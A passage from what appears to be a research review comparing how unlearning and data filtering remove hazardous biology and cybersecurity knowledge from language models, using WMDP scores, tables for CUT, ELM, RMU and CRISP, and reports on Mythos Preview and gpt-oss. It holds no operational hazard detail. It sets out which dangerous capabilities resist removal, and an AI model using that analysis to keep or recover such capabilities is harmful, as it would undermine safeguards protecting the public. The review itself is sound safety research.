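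If damage to harmless virology fell as its overlap with dangerous knowledge fell, developers could reduce the damage by training models differently. If the damage stayed the same in models that clearly separated the two, the most likely reason would be that both kinds of work need the same facts, which rearranging the weights can't change. If the training couldn't separate them at all, that would support the view that they are too entangled to separate.

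The experiment would be hard to run. The models would have to be large enough to contain the hazardous knowledge, and models the size of these six probably aren't. Experts would also have to label the hazardous virology, and the researchers probably couldn't publish the labels for others to check.

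## Whether biology and cybersecurity differ

Many of the experiments described so far removed knowledge of biology, and their results may not carry over to cybersecurity if the two subjects rest on different kinds of knowledge. A common claim is that hazardous biology consists largely of specific facts, which a developer can isolate, whereas writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) draws on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at ordinary coding.

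A fact here is something a sentence can state, such as the year a bridge opened. A skill applies to cases nobody has written down, such as working out whether a new bridge design will hold. Losing the skill harms a model more than forgetting the year, because the model then fails on every new design rather than on a few questions.

### Attack and defence, facts and skills

Li and colleagues write that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders, whereas some categories of biology knowledge are mainly useful for attacks, and a developer could remove them with little harm to defenders. Their example is the history of bioweapons programmes, which contributes little to vaccines or to general biology. They therefore expected the biology part of WMDP to be a more useful guide for unlearning than the cybersecurity part.

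This claim is about who needs the knowledge, which is separate from whether it consists of facts or skills. For example, vaccine designers need to know which features of a virus antibodies recognise, even though this is factual knowledge. Li and colleagues also offer their example as a judgement. They applied unlearning to hazardous biology as a whole and didn't test whether removing its history does less damage to other knowledge than removing the rest.

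### Where the damage fell

The scores for CUT, the team's earlier unlearning method, allow a rough comparison of biology and cybersecurity. Before unlearning, the model scored much closer to the 25% expected from guessing on some tests than on others, so the table gives the share of its points above 25% that it lost on each test.

| Share of above-chance score lost (%) | Zephyr-7B, biology | Zephyr-7B, computing | Yi-34B, biology | Yi-34B, computing |
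|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions | 89 | 100 | 88 | 80 |
| Nearest MMLU subject (virology or computer security) | 100 | 34 | 91 | 64 |
| College biology or college computer science | 2 | 12 | 10 | 36 |

In biology, the damage was concentrated in virology, and college biology lost little of its score. In computing, the subject nearest to cybersecurity kept more of its score than virology did, but Yi-34B lost over a third of its above-chance score in college computer science. If the claim is right, damage in cybersecurity should spread into the wider subject in this way.

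But other explanations are possible. CUT removed both subjects from the same model, so some of the damage in computing could have come from the biology training. The retain set was Wikipedia articles, which include much biology but little program code, so it probably protected ordinary biology better than ordinary computing. Virology was also damaged more than computer security in both models, which would be surprising if biology is easier to isolate.

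### CRISP's results in cybersecurity

Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP, which trains a model to suppress selected SAE features, on both subjects. These are the results for cybersecurity:

| Model and method | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | Retained computer science (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency | On topic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 41.0 | 54 | 61.2 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 61.3 |
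| ELM | 30.8 | 53 | 58.6 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 58.9 |
| RMU | 33.7 | 55 | 61.2 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 52.5 |
| CRISP | 29.4 | 53 | 58.9 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 33.9 | 39 | 46.3 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 52.6 |
| ELM | 28.9 | 29 | 38.7 | 0.76 | 1.36 | 43.3 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 36 | 44.8 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 44.8 |
| CRISP | 27.3 | 38 | 46.3 | 0.81 | 1.28 | 49.0 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other five scores, with the hazardous score subtracted from 100 and the two writing scores rescaled to 0–100. A harmonic mean falls sharply if any one of its parts is low.

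On Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP led the next-best method by 7.6 points in biology but only 2.8 in cybersecurity. On Gemma-2-2B, the leads were 4.8 and 4.2. The lead on Llama shrank because ELM, which badly damaged the model's writing in biology, did much better in cybersecurity. CRISP itself scored slightly higher overall in cybersecurity than in biology (61.7 compared with 60.1), and its lead over RMU grew from 7.6 points to 9.3. The smaller lead over the next-best method therefore may not mean that hazardous cybersecurity has fewer features of its own for CRISP to find.

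The side effects are also inconclusive. On Llama, CRISP lowered the MMLU score by 2.3 points in cybersecurity and 0.9 in biology, even though it removed far less hazardous knowledge in cybersecurity (11.6 points on WMDP, compared with 37.4). This is consistent with the idea that exploit writing depends on general ability. On Gemma, however, the MMLU score barely changed in either subject. Fluency fell less in cybersecurity than in biology on Llama (10% compared with 38%) but more on Gemma (23% compared with 14%).

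There was also little cybersecurity knowledge to remove from Gemma, which started less than nine points above guessing, compared with 30 points in biology. The test of retained knowledge has only about 100 questions, so each of CRISP's one-point losses amounts to about one question. With so little room for scores to move, even quite different methods will look alike. When Ashuach and colleagues plotted forgetting against retained computer science knowledge for 200 settings of each method, all three did about equally well on Llama.

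The retained questions cover school and college computer science but not computer security, where a defender would notice lost knowledge. They are also multiple-choice, so a model might still answer them correctly after becoming worse at writing programs.

### How the cybersecurity texts were collected

Both comparisons rely on texts that Li and colleagues gathered from GitHub. They searched for phrases such as "firewall bypass" and "network sniffing" for the forget set, then had a language model rate the passages. They searched for phrases such as "data structures" and "databases" for the retain set.

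A keyword identifies a text's topic but not its purpose. One of the phrases for the forget set was "fuzzing", which means feeding a program large amounts of random input to see whether it crashes. Software companies do this to their own products. Passages were rated on whether they gave enough detail to carry out an offensive operation, but a detailed guide to fuzzing can help both attackers and defenders. The retain phrases cover ordinary computing and don't include defensive security. A method trained on these two sets could learn to distinguish security from databases without learning to distinguish attack from defence. If it then damages defensive knowledge, the choice of texts may be the cause, regardless of how the model stores that knowledge.

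The rating step also favoured instructions and code over general information, and the language model was instructed to reject material such as textbooks that lacked practical detail. The biology forget set consists of research papers, so only the cybersecurity texts were selected for procedures. CRISP also had less material for choosing features in cybersecurity, with only 986 texts in each set compared with 5,000 in biology.

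Some of the contrast between factual biology and skilful cybersecurity was built into the WMDP benchmark. In its first release, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions involved reviewing low-level machine instructions, reviewing functions in a program, or analysing network data. Li and colleagues wrote these questions to measure how well a model reasons about such material. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably read in training, so the team warns that memorised facts may be over-represented among them.

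Sondej and Yang reduced this problem by selecting facts in both subjects and leaving out questions that test skills. They found that CIR far outperformed the next-best method in cybersecurity as well as in biology. At least some cybersecurity facts can evidently be removed with little damage to the model's general abilities, although the set was small and carefully chosen.

### Four subjects in one model

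Roland and colleagues compared the subjects more evenly in their main GRAM experiment, where virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code each had one module and the same amount of text. To study each subject separately, they turned up one module at a time by multiplying its output by a weight *t* between 0 and 1.

All four subjects behaved alike. As *t* rose, the compute ratio on the module's own subject climbed steadily to about 1 (about 0.98 in virology), where the model predicted that text about as well as an ordinary model would. The ratio on general text stayed close to 1 throughout. By this measure, the researchers could switch cybersecurity and code on and off with as little effect on general text as they could virology.

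But the cybersecurity texts were research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, not collections of exploits. When Roland and colleagues turned a module off, specialised words became harder to predict, while grammatical words hardly changed. The affected words included "attack" and "misclassify" in an example from cybersecurity, "viral" and "latency" in virology, and "fission" in nuclear physics. The researchers chose these sentences as illustrations, but they suggest that the cybersecurity module held the specialised content of a research field, which is closer to facts than to skill at breaking into software.

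Lisp is the closest thing to a skill in the experiment. The core had learned from 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages, about 60 times the amount of Lisp. Switching off the Lisp module removes what is particular to that language, while general programming ability presumably stays in the core. If exploit writing depends mostly on that general ability, switching off a module trained on exploits might leave much of the danger in place.

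### Why chemistry was left alone

Li and colleagues chose not to apply unlearning to chemistry because they doubted that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability. They didn't test this with an unlearning experiment, so their decision isn't evidence of how separable chemistry knowledge is from general ability.

Chemistry is hard to explain with a simple division between facts and skills. Much of it consists of facts about substances, so under that division it should be as easy to remove as biology. But losing even a simple fact can be harmful if many people have a legitimate use for it.

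Unlearning biology and cybersecurity had only a small effect on chemistry. After CUT, the chemistry score fell from 44.2% to 40.5% in Zephyr-7B and from 54.4% to 50.2% in Yi-34B, while the biology scores fell by 36 and 45 points. Any overlap between hazardous biology and chemistry in these models was too small for unlearning biology to remove most of the chemistry knowledge.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

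Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview supports the cybersecurity half of the claim. The company released the model in April 2026, but only to a limited group because of its hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, and say that the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws. If so, a developer who removed every text about hacking from the training data might still produce a model that is good at hacking.

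This developer's explanation of its own model includes no comparison with a similar model trained without security texts. A model can also learn about exploits from its general training text without anyone intending it to. General coding ability could therefore be necessary but not sufficient for writing exploits, in which case removing the specialised knowledge would still make the model less able to write them.

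Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review, confirms part of the improvement but doesn't test where it came from. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Only one of the benchmarks focuses on defence, so the combined score can't show whether attack and defence improved together.

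The gain in finding flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers, was less clear. Organisations with access to the model reported many more serious flaws than before, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and Epoch AI found no public benchmark hard enough to measure further progress. The uneven result is therefore weak evidence against a single general ability behind both skills. A more direct test would be to suppress a model's hacking ability during training and measure the effect on its ordinary coding.

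### Biology is not only facts

The biology half of the claim also has problems. OpenAI reduced the biology-related text in the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight language models. It expected them to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), their biology performance was nevertheless in line with the trend.

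OpenAI saw no visible effect from cutting back the texts that contain hazardous biology, which suggests that this knowledge is more than a list of facts. The models may have learned enough from the remaining texts, or they may have made up the difference by reasoning. OpenAI compared two models that also differ in other ways, so its result is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, whose filters brought scores on one version of the WMDP biology test close to guessing. However, those models were much less capable and had less general ability to compensate for the missing texts. For models trained on genetic sequences rather than ordinary text, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that dual-use signals may remain even after developers exclude the hazardous data.

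### A difference between subjects or between datasets

The evidence supports a distinction between facts and skills better than one between biology and cybersecurity. In both subjects, researchers have removed selected facts with little general damage, while broader ability seems hard to isolate. Cybersecurity may well involve more skill, which would fit Anthropic's account and Yi-34B's losses in college computer science. But the unlearning experiments used research papers for biology but code and instructions for cybersecurity, and the number of texts and starting scores also differed, so the results can't show how much of the contrast is due to the subject itself.

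A fair comparison of biology and cybersecurity would use matched sets of facts and procedures from each, start from similar scores, and check after removal whether the model can still write working programs and help with ordinary laboratory problems. Without such a comparison, a developer has little reason to expect that a method that removes facts about biological viruses will also remove the ability to write exploits. Biology may also not remain the easier case, because a model that reasons better can do more with the harmless biology it keeps.
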